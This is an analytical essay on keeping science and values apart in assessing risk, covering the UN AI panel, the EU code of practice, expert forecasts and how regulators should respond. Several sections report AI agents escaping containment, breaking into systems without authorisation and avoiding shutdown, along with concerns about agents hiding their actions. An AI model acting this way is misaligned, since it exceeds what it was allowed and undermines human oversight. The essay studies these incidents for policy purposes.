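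The most serious objection to separate outputs is that a label such as "science only" can hide choices based on values. Readers may suspect that a merged report contains value judgments, but such a label encourages them to stop looking. *Understanding Risk* points out that research on drunk driving that concentrates on drivers draws attention away from the design of cars and roads, even if every finding is correct. It also criticises the standard statistical practice of assuming that a hazard has no effect until the data show otherwise, because this places the burden of proof on the people who want to restrict the hazard.

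Assessors can avoid most of this problem by naming each output after the question it answers. The heading "Probability of more than a million deaths, or losses of $100 billion, by September 2030" is clumsy, but readers can see from it that someone chose the two thresholds and the date, which they couldn't tell from the heading "Scientific findings".

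## How scientific panels and regulators draw the line

Public bodies tried to keep findings separate from decisions long before they had to assess AI. In the late 1970s, US agencies were deciding which suspected carcinogens to restrict, and critics accused them of adjusting the science to suit decisions they had already made. An industry group proposed moving all such assessments to a central scientific panel. Congress ordered a study, and a National Research Council committee published it in 1983 as *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*, often called the Red Book.

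### The Red Book

The committee divided the work into risk assessment and risk management. In risk assessment, scientists ask whether a chemical can cause a disease, how the risk rises with the dose, how large a dose people receive, and how many cases will result. In risk management, officials decide what to do, considering costs, law and politics.

Suppose each microgram of a solvent per litre of drinking water adds a lifetime cancer risk of 1 in 100,000, and two million people drink water containing 3 micrograms per litre:

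3 × 0.00001 × 2,000,000 = 60

The assessors would report 60 extra cases. The managers would decide whether 60 is too many and who should pay for filters.

The committee rejected the central panel. It recommended that each agency both assess risks and decide how to respond, but keep the two jobs distinct. Before making a decision, the agency would publish a written assessment showing which conclusions rested on science and which on policy. The committee also knew that assessors make policy choices of their own, such as whether to count benign tumours in rats. It advised agencies to settle these choices in general guidelines, so that nobody could make them after seeing which answer suited a particular product.

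The division has survived in amended form. Philosophers doubted that any estimate could be free of values, but a more practical complaint was that scientists working alone could spend years on a question that didn't affect the decision. *Understanding Risk* recommended that the people affected help choose the questions. In 2009, *Science and Decisions*, a report by another National Research Council committee, proposed that agencies list the measures they might take before assessing the risks under each, while still forbidding managers to dictate the results.

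The Red Book provides for predictive and normative judgments but hardly for exploratory ones. Its first step begins with a chemical that someone already suspects of causing harm.

### Climate scientists' calibrated words

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has assessed climate research for governments since 1988, uses two scales. Its scientists rate their *confidence* in a finding on five levels, from very low to very high, based on how good the evidence is and how consistent it is. Where they can estimate a probability, they also state a *likelihood*, using words that each stand for a set range of probabilities.

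| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The IPCC's 2021 report on the physical science uses likelihood and confidence scales to separate predictions from possibilities. If emissions are very high, the sea will *likely* rise by 0.63 to 1.01 metres by 2100. The scientists add, with low confidence, that they cannot rule out a rise approaching 2 metres, because they do not understand ice sheets well enough. A harbour authority can plan for the first figure and check whether its sea wall could be raised if the second came true. Both figures assume very high emissions, and the IPCC does not estimate how likely those are.

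David Budescu and colleagues found in 2009 that readers took "very likely" to mean a probability well below the IPCC's 90% threshold. Later experiments showed that printing the numbers beside the words helped readers interpret them as intended.

The IPCC deliberately leaves normative judgments out of its reports. The reports are meant to be neutral about policy, and governments set targets elsewhere, as they did in the Paris Agreement. But governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line. At a 2014 meeting in Berlin, they removed figures that grouped countries' emissions by income, although the underlying report kept the information. The figures were factual, but they had obvious implications for who should cut emissions.

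In *Cartography of Pathways* (2015), the economist Ottmar Edenhofer, who co-chaired the IPCC's work on cutting emissions, and the philosopher Martin Kowarsch proposed a different role for such panels. They accept that facts and values are entangled, and they want scientists to act as mapmakers who set out several policy routes with the costs and side effects of each. One route to a temperature target might rely on burning crops for energy, which could raise food prices. Governments that see this may choose another route or reconsider the target. The scientists make no recommendations, but they do investigate what follows from different values. Someone still has to decide which routes to include, and a government is unlikely to choose one that was left out.

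### A UN panel for AI

The UN General Assembly used the IPCC's language when it created a similar body for AI in August 2025. Its *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) asks the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI for an annual report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The panel has 40 members, with no more than two from any country or employer. Governments and others discuss policy in a different body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The UN has therefore assigned scientific assessment and policy discussion to separate institutions, which the Red Book committee declined to do.

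At the launch of the panel's first report on 1 July 2026, its co-chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, explained why the panel keeps scientific findings separate from preferences. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, he called truth and preferences two different kinds of objects and said that "when they mix, the truth gets distorted". He gave the example of the political wrangling over the IPCC's summary. A reporter from the news agency AFP objected that the IPCC had spent years describing the science without recommendations, and that "it didn't work". Bengio replied that the Dialogue exists to discuss what people want. The IPCC's experience is weak evidence against the panel's approach, because governments had many other reasons for acting slowly on climate change.

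The Dialogue may not settle how much risk is tolerable, since nobody is required to do so. It meets for up to two days a year. The first meeting had to produce a summary by its co-chairs, and the co-chairs of the second are to seek "common understandings on priority areas". The resolution also excludes military AI from the scope of both bodies, so the panel cannot explore some of the more worrying possibilities.

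Tony Oweke, who had represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, analyzed the panel's independence in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank. Oweke explains that governments help choose the IPCC's questions and review its drafts, while the AI panel works without them. That protects it from deletions like the one in Berlin. But governments could not agree on detailed rules for the panel, so its leaders have to write the procedures they will administer. Oweke also points out that four of the 40 members have their main jobs at large US technology companies. The resolution requires members to disclose conflicts of interest but does not specify what should happen after they do.

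The panel also worked faster than the IPCC, whose assessments take six or seven years. The panel's other co-chair, the journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner Maria Ressa, said at the launch that members had written the report in about a month and a half.

### Sorting the executive summary

In its *Preliminary Report*, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) describes its mandate as strictly scientific. The following statements, paraphrased from the executive summary, show how different kinds of judgment appear together.

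| Statement | Kind | What a reader would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Over a billion people use conversational AI every week. | Observation | How the panel counted people who use several services |
| AI systems in laboratories have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. | Observation | How often, and in what tests |
| If progress continues at the present rate, AI agents will soon complete tasks that take programmers days or weeks. | Conditional forecast | A date and a success rate |
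| Poor risk management may lead to catastrophic outcomes as AI improves. | Exploration | The steps from one to the other |
| Concentrated control of AI could enable authoritarian capture. | Exploration | The same |
| Safe use requires policies that give fair access and protect children from exploitation. | Norm combined with a claim about means | Who must act, and what counts as fair |

The conditional forecast is the easiest to improve. The panel cites a study in which the length of software tasks that AI can complete doubled every four to seven months. Suppose a system can now manage a four-hour task. Reaching a 40-hour working week would take

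log₂(40 ÷ 4) ≈ 3.3 doublings

or about 13 months at the faster rate and 23 at the slower. "Within one to two years, if the trend continues" would have been just as short as "soon", and events could have shown whether it was accurate.

The summary does mention some steps that could lead to the catastrophic outcomes, such as novices who might use AI for cyberattacks or in biotechnology, and AI agents that might evade human control. But readers have to turn from page 9 to page 45 to learn that the malicious use of biological and chemical technologies is among the subjects on which the panel "cannot yet draw confident scientific conclusions". A minister who reads only the summary will see "may" and not know whether the panel thinks the probability is tiny or unknown.

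The panel separates science from policy fairly well in the summary. It never uses the word "should" there, but writes "requires" and "necessary", which are acceptable in a non-prescriptive report if readers share the goal. Most readers probably want fair access and protection for children. The summary's description of good jobs, which includes "worker autonomy" and "social dignity", is more open to dispute, and the panel does not present it as one goal among several.

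The panel separates these judgments less well in the body of the report. It writes that AI agents are a step change that "demands action", and that "legal incentives are needed" for safer systems. It says the "most urgent governance shift required" is from moderating content to regulating the systems that spread it. This ranks policies by urgency, which is hard to do without a view of what matters most. The panel also calls for rules to ensure that society does not build or deploy systems "with a potential for catastrophic harm". Taken literally, that is a tolerability threshold of zero, far stricter than the 10% threshold that Saeri and colleagues discussed. The panel probably did not mean it literally, but it does not explain in the report what level it did mean.

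Predictions are the least common of the three outputs. The report lists short-term, medium-term and long-term developments, ending with self-improving AI, but gives no dates or probabilities. It cites one large survey forecast, about productivity, whose meaning is unclear. The main text gives 1.2% a year as AI's *contribution* to US productivity growth by 2030, while a footnote gives the same figure as *total* productivity growth. If productivity would have grown by 0.8% a year without AI, AI adds 1.2 percentage points on the first reading and 0.4 on the second.

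The way the panel reached agreement also makes its exploration weaker than it seems. Ressa described the report as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", since the most contested findings needed the most evidence and negotiation. Requiring this is sensible for factual findings, but for early warnings it has the same effect as averaging scores in a horizon scan, where a danger that only one of 40 members understands is likely to disappear. The panel could keep its consensus text and add a short list of possibilities that individual members wanted to record, with their reasons.

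### Opinions next to the report

The co-chairs put their stronger opinions in a personal message, which the panel's *Preliminary Report* web page lists as a separate document. Media Rights Agenda's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance* quotes the message as warning of "risks whose magnitude is grossly underestimated". Calling a risk underestimated requires an estimate to compare it with, and the report contains none for catastrophic risk. Still, a signed message is a good place for such a judgment, because readers can see whose it is.

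The separation is harder to maintain in publicity. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) issued a press release in which Ressa called the risks "too high" and UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged leaders to act "without delay". The panel's report said that including neglected languages requires investment. Media Rights Agenda reported that the panel "calls for greater investment" in data for those languages, a small and understandable change that turns a claim about means into a demand.

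Critics also find value judgments in what the panel chose to describe. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects to its definition of AI as systems that "perceive, learn and act". The OECD's 2019 definition referred to "human-defined objectives", but the panel's definition mentions neither objectives nor the people who set them. Salvaggio worries that policymakers who rely on it will overlook developers' responsibility. That could happen, but the definition did not stop the panel itself from pointing to developers. As Salvaggio acknowledges, the same report attributes harm from AI persuasion mainly to "design and deployment decisions".

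### The exchange of September 2026

The panel published its first thematic brief on 21 September 2026, after AI agents being tested at OpenAI broke into parts of another company's systems. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* reviews options used in other industries without recommending any, and gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control.

At an event that day, a reporter asked panel members about recent warnings from former AI company employees. Jacob Coxon, formerly of Anthropic and OpenAI, had said that the people building AI thought it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". An engineer who had left Google DeepMind in July had said it might already be "too late to avoid" humanity's destruction. New Vision's *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks* (2026) carries AFP's account of the replies. Joëlle Barral, a panel member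 and Google DeepMind executive, said that "investing in fear is not that helpful". Ressa complained that people treat AI risk either as the end of everything or as something that hardly matters.

Bengio distinguished what scientists know about the risks from what they can only "plausibly extrapolate", where experts still disagree, and added that "someone else can also shout very loudly". One example is Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who had already put the chance of the world ending by 2030 at 0%, according to *AI“末日论”被联合国专家驳斥* (陈, 2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper *Global Times*. That is also a forecast, and no evidence could justify a probability of exactly zero.

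The two warnings are not quite forecasts. Coxon's combines a claim about what developers believe, which a survey could test, with a statement about what "could" happen. The engineer's also describes a possibility, though a very strong one. The experiments on "can" and "will" suggest that many people will still have heard both as predictions. Critics are right to ask for the evidence and the steps behind the warnings, but they can't refute them just by showing that extinction by 2030 is unlikely.

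There is a reasonable case for raising the alarm. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 0.3% probability that AI would kill more than 10% of humanity by 2030. That is at least 800 million people, so the expected toll is at least

0.003 × 800 million = 2.4 million deaths

Someone who accepts this figure can think disaster very unlikely and still want governments to treat it as urgent. People inside AI companies may also have seen evidence they cannot publish. Calm warnings may also go unheard. Ressa herself had said in July that careful, hedged warnings are "quiet by nature" and lose to louder ones.

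Other prominent people also issued warnings that month. CNA's *UN calls for 'urgent action' to rein in AI* (2026) reports that the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, had written to governments and AI developers about "unprecedented risks". Deccan Chronicle's *UN Calls for 'Urgent Action' To Rein In AI* (2026) adds that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a coordinated slowdown, with public support from Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman. At least some of these people probably understand the technology, but their agreement doesn't supply the missing evidence. Company leaders may have commercial reasons for wanting everyone to slow down together, and Barral's employer has its own interest in keeping people calm.

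Loud warnings have a drawback that the people who give them may underrate. If someone says that AI could kill everyone by 2030 and it doesn't, many people will remember a failed prediction, even if the warning was justified. A better warning would use separate sentences for how the outcome could happen, how likely the speaker thinks it is, and what the speaker wants done.

Bengio's distinction would help with the first of these but not the second. "Plausibly extrapolated" covers risks of both 0.1% and 20%, and a government might respond to them very differently. The brief follows the same division. Its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, says the brief separates what the incident shows from what might happen later, and that uncertainty is not evidence that AI will stay controllable. Both points are sound, but the panel could have gone further by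 asking its 40 members for their individual probabilities and publishing the spread, with a warning about how unreliable such numbers are.

The press release was also less restrained than the panel members had asked others to be. It stated that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling" and quoted a member on what "we need" to do. UN News then ran the story under the headline *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance*, although the brief made no recommendations.

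Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object to the brief for another reason. They argue that by choosing this incident and discussing it mainly as a problem with the AI's goals, the panel drew attention away from the company that built and tested the system. They think liability for corporate misconduct is already sufficient grounds for action, without appealing to disputed catastrophes. They are right that the framing matters, since a reader who sees a technical failure will look for a technical remedy. But an agent can have both harmful goals and a negligent developer, and the brief does discuss liability. A fuller assessment would have investigated both explanations and left blame to a court or regulator.

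The panel's later work may come closer to Edenhofer and Kowarsch's map. UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, a summary of a brief listed in November 2026, says that countries can take different routes depending on their needs and resources, and that developing the most advanced models is only one route.

### The International AI Safety Report

Bengio also chairs an older assessment, the International AI Safety Report. The UK government's announcement, *First International AI Safety Report to inform discussions at AI Action Summit*, described the 2025 edition as inspired by the IPCC and listed 100 experts put forward by 30 countries and several international bodies. The second edition appeared in February 2026. Asked what had changed, Bengio named the rapid rise of autonomous agents as a key emerging risk, according to dig.watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital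 Ministers Of* (2026). Because Bengio leads both this report and the UN panel, agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected groups would be.

The 2026 report endorses no policy. For each risk, it sets out the evidence, the gaps in that evidence, the available safeguards and the difficulties policymakers face. This is more convenient than the UN panel's arrangement because readers find the uncertainty next to the risk. According to the report, AI progress could plausibly slow down, continue at its present pace or accelerate sharply by 2030. The report does not say how likely each course is, so it explores possible futures well but offers little prediction.

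The report deliberately makes no normative judgments, but it shows who has been making them. Several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Acting on that possibility without waiting for a probability was a sensible use of an exploratory judgment. But the companies themselves also made the normative judgment that the remaining risk was acceptable with the extra safeguards in place.

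### The EU's code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, turns that decision into a separate step. Companies can sign the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to the most advanced models and requires signatories to go through three stages:

1. *Identification.* The company lists the serious risks that its model could pose. The list must include weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, and the company must also look for others.
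2. *Analysis.* It tests the model, works out how harm could happen, and estimates its probability and severity.
3. *Acceptance.* It compares the results with criteria that it has defined in advance, and may go ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable.

Koessler and Schuett recommend nearly the same three stages. The code even calls for companies to estimate when they will have a model that reaches a higher risk level than their existing ones, and they may give a range of dates or a probability distribution. None of the scientific panels asks as much of its own members. But the analysis can be much vaguer, because companies may describe a risk as "moderate" or place it on a matrix instead of giving figures.

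The same company both analyzes the risk and decides whether to accept it, even though the written procedure separates the two steps. Suppose a model succeeds at 12% of a set of difficult cyberattack tasks, and two companies each add a safety margin of five percentage points, making 17%. The first company's limit is 20%, so it releases the model, while the second company's limit is 15%, so it does not. Both have followed the procedure and agree about the evidence, and they differ only in how much risk they are willing to impose on other people.

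The code requires companies to justify their criteria, and EU officials can question them. It does not set a common limit or require companies to consult the public. Outsiders may be unable to compare the criteria, because companies have to publish only summaries, and only where these are needed to assess or reduce the risks. The AI Act separately allows a panel of independent scientists to alert officials to new dangers, which adds to the exploratory output but not the normative one. The code lacks a public judgment of how much risk is acceptable. The EU could supply one without changing the analysis, by setting a maximum level for each of the four listed risks and explaining how it chose those levels.

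## Using disagreement between the outputs to guide oversight

A regulator may receive a forecast, a list of warnings and a set of value judgments that support different conclusions. Examining how they disagree will often be more useful than telling the assessors to agree on a single answer, because different kinds of disagreement call for different responses.

| What the outputs show | Response | Invented example |
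|---|---|---|
| Low forecast, accumulating signals | Test, require reports, set a review trigger | Forecasters give a national blackout a 2% chance, but reports of new malware keep arriving. |
| Likely and unacceptable | Require safeguards | Attacks will probably close ten hospitals next year, and the official limit is two. |
| Desirable but improbable | Find the obstacle | Nearly everyone wants hospitals to share data about attacks, and hardly anyone expects them to. |
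| Agreed values, disputed facts | Run a test, if the result could change the decision | Everyone would ban a model that greatly helps attackers, but testers disagree about whether this one does. |
| Agreed facts, disputed values | Make a political decision | Everyone accepts that a safeguard would prevent blackouts and expose private records. |

When the forecast is low but signals accumulate, the regulator should first ask whether the forecasters knew about the signals. If they didn't, they should forecast again. If they did and still say 2%, raising the figure because of the malware would count the same evidence twice. A 2% chance may not justify replacing every power company's computers, but it can justify cheaper steps that would show whether 2% is wrong. The regulator can test the malware against current defences and require companies to report attacks. It can also set a review trigger,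 which is an event chosen in advance that obliges it to reconsider, such as self-rewriting malware first reaching a power station's control systems. Without a trigger, officials may dismiss each new signal as too small to matter.

The case for compulsory safeguards is simplest when a harm is likely and exceeds a limit that someone with authority set beforehand. The regulator still needs to make another prediction, about whether the safeguards work. Saeri and colleagues point out that a catastrophic risk that nobody can reduce may call for limiting deployment or preparing society to cope, while they would expect a different approach to a moderate risk with an easy fix.

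When people agree about the facts but disagree about values, commissioning more research can be a way to avoid deciding. For example, people in a city and in the countryside around it may accept the same forecast of blackouts but disagree about who should lose power first. A legislature can settle that disagreement, but another year of modelling won't.

These patterns are rough, and they depend on each other. A 2% chance is low for the closure of one hospital and very high for a million deaths, so calling a forecast "low" requires some idea of what is tolerable. An event can also fit several patterns, because it may be evidence about more than one kind of harm.

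### Global rules that experts want and may not get

The best evidence about desirable but improbable outcomes in AI policy comes from a Policy Delphi, a survey designed to bring out disagreement. For *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen and colleagues invited 203 specialists in mid-2024 and received answers from 29 over two rounds. One first-round statement was that robust instruments of global AI governance would exist by the end of the decade, through treaties or bodies such as the UN. The experts rated how desirable and how probable this was.

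| Rating | Desirability | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (very desirable or very likely) | 57% | 5% |
| 4 | 29% | 23% |
| 3 | 10% | 36% |
| 2 | 5% | 32% |
| 1 (very undesirable or very unlikely) | 0% | 5% |

So 86% found global governance desirable, while 28% thought it likely. Ojanen and colleagues call this kind of difference a desirability-probability gap.

The 28% is a share of experts, not a probability, and represents only about six of the 21 or 22 people who answered the question. The most common rating for probability was neutral, which suggests that the panel was closer to undecided than to pessimistic. The 86% also needs caution, because experts can call something desirable without weighing it against other goals. They also wanted more citizen participation in AI governance, but ranked it last when they had to order a list of priorities. Ojanen and colleagues suggest that the experts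 doubted it was feasible. The experts may also just have wanted other things more.

Ojanen and colleagues propose two obstacles to global AI rules. The first is that laws take years to pass while the technology keeps changing. In their survey, 81% of the experts thought AI would develop too fast for governments over the next ten years. The second is the idea of an "AI race", which makes any country that regulates seem likely to lose.

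In the second round, experts scored the UN considerably lower than technical standards bodies or international agreements as a forum that could matter for global cooperation, and they doubted its speed and effectiveness. The choice of forum may therefore be part of the obstacle, and if so, a government could start with standards. Within the EU, the experts put most weight on giving the authorities enough resources to enforce the AI Act, which 84% rated as important. A staff shortage is easier to confirm and fix than rivalry between superpowers.

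These explanations come partly from written comments and partly from the researchers' interpretation. It would have helped to ask each expert what would have to change before they called global governance likely. The panel included only two people from industry in the first round and one in the second, so it may have missed obstacles that companies know about or create.

Publishing a low forecast can make the outcome less likely. If every government reads that global rules are improbable, they may all decide not to negotiate. Assessors can reduce this danger by publishing a conditional forecast, such as the probability of a treaty if the US and China both support one.

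### Eighth in concern, twentieth in severity

Outputs from the same panel can also disagree. Saeri and colleagues asked all their experts to name the three AI risks that concerned them most over the next five years. Overreliance, which means trusting or using AI more than is safe, ranked eighth of the 24 risks in their answers but only 20th by expected severity.

Saeri and colleagues offer two explanations. The experts rated severity only for risks they knew about, but they could name any risk as a top concern, so those who knew little about overreliance may have chosen it because it was easy to picture. Or they may have cared about something the severity scale did not capture. That seems plausible, since the scale has columns for deaths, money and privacy but none for people gradually losing skills or the habit of thinking for themselves.

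If familiarity explains the disagreement, a regulator can mostly rely on the severity ratings. If the scale left out a harm, someone should add it and ask again. Researchers could begin by checking who named overreliance as a top concern. If the people who rated its severity named it as often as everyone else, familiarity would be a weaker explanation.

The mismatch may also be smaller than it looks. The five highest severity scores differ by only 0.05 points on a five-point scale, so small changes could move a risk several places. The two lists measure different things, so a risk can reach eighth place because a worried minority chose it, even if most experts think it mild.

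### What a decisive test is worth

When experts agree about values but dispute the facts, a regulator has to decide whether to pay for more evidence. Suppose a safeguard costs 10 and would certainly prevent a loss of 100. Optimists think the probability of that loss without the safeguard is 5%, and pessimists think it is 20%. Their expected losses are 5 and 20, so only the pessimists would pay 10 for the safeguard. A regulator that averages the two probabilities gets 12.5%, expects to lose 12.5, and buys the safeguard.

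Now suppose the regulator thinks that either camp is equally likely to be right and that a test could show which. If the optimists are right, it can skip the safeguard and expect to lose 5. If the pessimists are right, it pays 10:

½ × 5 + ½ × 10 = 7.5

This is 2.5 less than the 10 it would have spent without a test, so the test is worth up to 2.5. A reader could not work this out from the average alone, because a panel whose members all said 12.5% would have the same average but no disagreement for the test to resolve.

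The value of the test also depends on how bad the loss is. If the public regards it as three times as bad, so that it counts as 300, even the optimists expect to lose 15 and want the safeguard. The experts still disagree just as much about the probability, but the test is worth nothing because neither result would change the decision.

| Size of the loss | Optimists | Pessimists | Value of a decisive test |
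|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Don't buy | Don't buy | 0 |
| 80 | Don't buy | Buy | 3 |
| 100 | Don't buy | Buy | 2.5 |
| 150 | Don't buy | Buy | 1.25 |
| 300 | Buy | Buy | 0 |

A regulator therefore can't tell whether research is worth funding until someone has decided roughly how much the harm matters. In this example, the test has value only for losses between 50 and 200.

Real tests are worth less than this because few are decisive. If the loss is 100, a test that identified the correct camp 80% of the time would be worth 1, and one that was right two-thirds of the time would be worth nothing. Delay also reduces a test's value. If a quarter of the danger came before the result, and the safeguard still cost 10 afterwards, even a decisive test would be worth nothing. But if the regulator could pay for the safeguard monthly, keeping it during the test and dropping it after a reassuring result,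 the test would be worth about 1.9.

### Two camps and eight weeks of argument

The camps in the debate about AI catastrophe are much further apart than 5% and 20%. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports on an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree investigate their disagreement together. It involved 22 people and ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023. Eleven were domain experts concerned about AI, and the other eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters.

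The participants read background material, debated online and on video calls, and searched for "cruxes", the questions whose answers would most change their views on whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Most of these questions had answers due by 2030. The researchers defined an existential catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31 hours.

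Their views hardly changed. The concerned group's median probability fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The debate may not have caused the concerned group's drop. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three attributed the change to the attention that policymakers and the public had begun to give AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

Rosenberg and colleagues examined four possible sources of the disagreement.

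| Possible source | What they found |
|---|---|
| Little effort, or misunderstanding | Moderate evidence against, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well |
| Different expectations up to 2030 | Explains little of the gap |
| Different expectations for the long term | Substantial evidence for |
| Different views of how the world works | Often connected to the disagreement |

One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI had developed dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. On average, learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

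Much of the remaining disagreement was about speed. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people at almost all economically important mental work by 2100. They also gave fairly similar probabilities to a set of terrible outcomes happening within the next thousand years, 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics. But the concerned group's median estimate for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group often started from the observation that more intelligent species have driven less intelligent ones extinct.

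A regulator should therefore not expect one more test to bring these camps into agreement by 2030, but it may not need them to agree. If a safeguard would certainly prevent the catastrophe, both groups should want it if it costs less than 0.12% of the loss, and neither should want it if it costs more than 20%. They disagree about any cost between those limits, and the upper limit is more than 160 times the lower. But the loss is so large that many affordable measures could fall below the lower limit, even if they remove only a small part of the risk. One sceptic argued that a 1% and a 25% chance of most of humanity dying were both "too damn high" and so called for the same policy.

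The group was small, and the researchers chose its members because they disagreed, so we can't infer from it how opinion divides among experts in general. It is also unclear how unusual such stubbornness is. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations described some change of belief, 24% described none, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. Some of those scholars had run new studies together, whereas the participants in the AI project mostly had to argue about existing evidence.

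### OpenAI's misbehaving agents

In 2026 OpenAI began publishing cases in which its AI agents had done things nobody authorised. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) described the first reports under a new disclosure framework in September. By mid-October there were 19 cases, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). In some, agents got into systems or used resources without permission, and OpenAI rated two of the latest four cases as "critical". Most of the 19 dated from May or June, and OpenAI took months to notice or disclose them.

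A regulator's response should depend on which harm it is considering. Agents under test have repeatedly gained unauthorised access, so this is likely to continue wherever developers don't add safeguards, and few people would defend it. This supports making safeguards compulsory, whatever anyone thinks about human extinction. OpenAI says it has since strengthened its security, cut models off from the live internet during training and evaluation, and extended its monitoring. A regulator could require similar measures from every developer of comparable agents.

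A severe and lasting loss of human control is a different harm. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert put the probability of an AI-caused global catastrophe by 2030 at 0.3%, probably before most of these cases became public. Because the forecast is low but signals are accumulating, the regulator should ask for a new forecast, commission tests, require reports and set a trigger.

A regulator also needs to know what the signals mean. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), from the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, gives two readings of the most serious breach it describes. The immediate lesson is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity. The more serious worry is that today's training may produce agents that pursue their own goals and hide what they do. Counting successful breaches can't distinguish between these readings, because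 better security would reduce breaches in either case. The regulator should therefore also ask for the number of attempts. If agents in sealed tests keep trying to get out, better security has not solved the whole problem.

The figure of 19 is hard to interpret without knowing how many times OpenAI ran its agents. Nineteen cases in ten thousand runs would be much more worrying than nineteen in a hundred million. An increase in reports may also mean that the company is looking harder for such cases.

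Because of the delays, a regulator that counted published cases at the end of June would have missed most of those from May and June. The smaller number of cases from later months does not yet show that OpenAI's fixes worked, since more may come to light. A useful reporting rule would set a deadline for disclosure and require the date of each incident, the date of its discovery, the total number of runs, and who or what did the checking. This last detail matters because the most recent of the 19 cases involved a model that OpenAI was using to grade other models.

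### The EU's scientific panel

The EU's AI Act includes a procedure for turning expert suspicion into an official inquiry. It provides for a scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts, separate from the UN's panel. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), the panel can send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules for general-purpose models. The panel must have reason to suspect that a model either poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the Act's conditions for "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations.

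A simple majority of the panel has to approve an alert, which must set out the facts and the reasons. The Commission may then demand documents, evaluate the model or request changes from the company, but it does not have to do any of these.

"Reason to suspect" is a sensible standard for an exploratory judgment, because the experts don't have to give a probability. Majority approval is less suitable because, like the UN panel's search for consensus, it can exclude a danger that only a few members understand. The Act partly makes up for this by letting a third of the members ask the Commission to request information from a company, though the AI Office may refuse. These requests sensibly need less support than alerts, since a needless request does little harm.

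The panel does not appear to have issued an alert yet. The European Commission called a special meeting of the panel on 9 October 2026 to discuss incidents of loss of control. The Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November, reports that the panel has since contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information from OpenAI and Anthropic. The AI Office asked the companies about every case in which a model had escaped containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had changed. The Commission neither mentions nor denies an alert. An alert might have added little by then, because the incidents were public and the AI Office was already asking about them. The procedure will matter more when the panel notices something that officials have missed.

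The panel could have been useful earlier. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap* that the Commission planned to rely on the panel's alerts for the year before gaining its full powers in August 2026. But the Commission did not appoint the panel's members until 1 June 2026, so nobody could send an alert for about ten of those twelve months.

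Two other obstacles could limit what an alert achieves. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff when the Commission's new powers began. It is also unclear whether the Act covers models that escape while a company is still testing them, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). If it doesn't, the panel could identify a real danger that the Commission has no power to address without a change in the law.

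Officials should also be careful about treating an alert as independent confirmation of other warnings. Yoshua Bengio co-chairs the UN panel and is a member of the EU one. The EU panel's chair and vice-chair both co-authored the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, which has many co-authors, most of whom contributed as participants.

### False alarms

Any review trigger will sometimes produce false alarms. Suppose a company's agents cause an average of one serious incident per quarter, and incidents occur independently. A regulator wants to notice if the average rises to three. It could start a review after any quarter with at least three incidents, or only after one with at least five.

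| Incidents needed in one quarter | Chance of a false alarm within two years | Chance of noticing the rise in its first quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 49% | 58% |
| 5 | 3% | 18% |

The lower trigger is better if it only starts a review, since noticing a real change early is worth one needless review every few years. It would be a poor rule for suspending a company's research. A regulator could use both triggers, asking questions after three incidents and imposing temporary restrictions after five.

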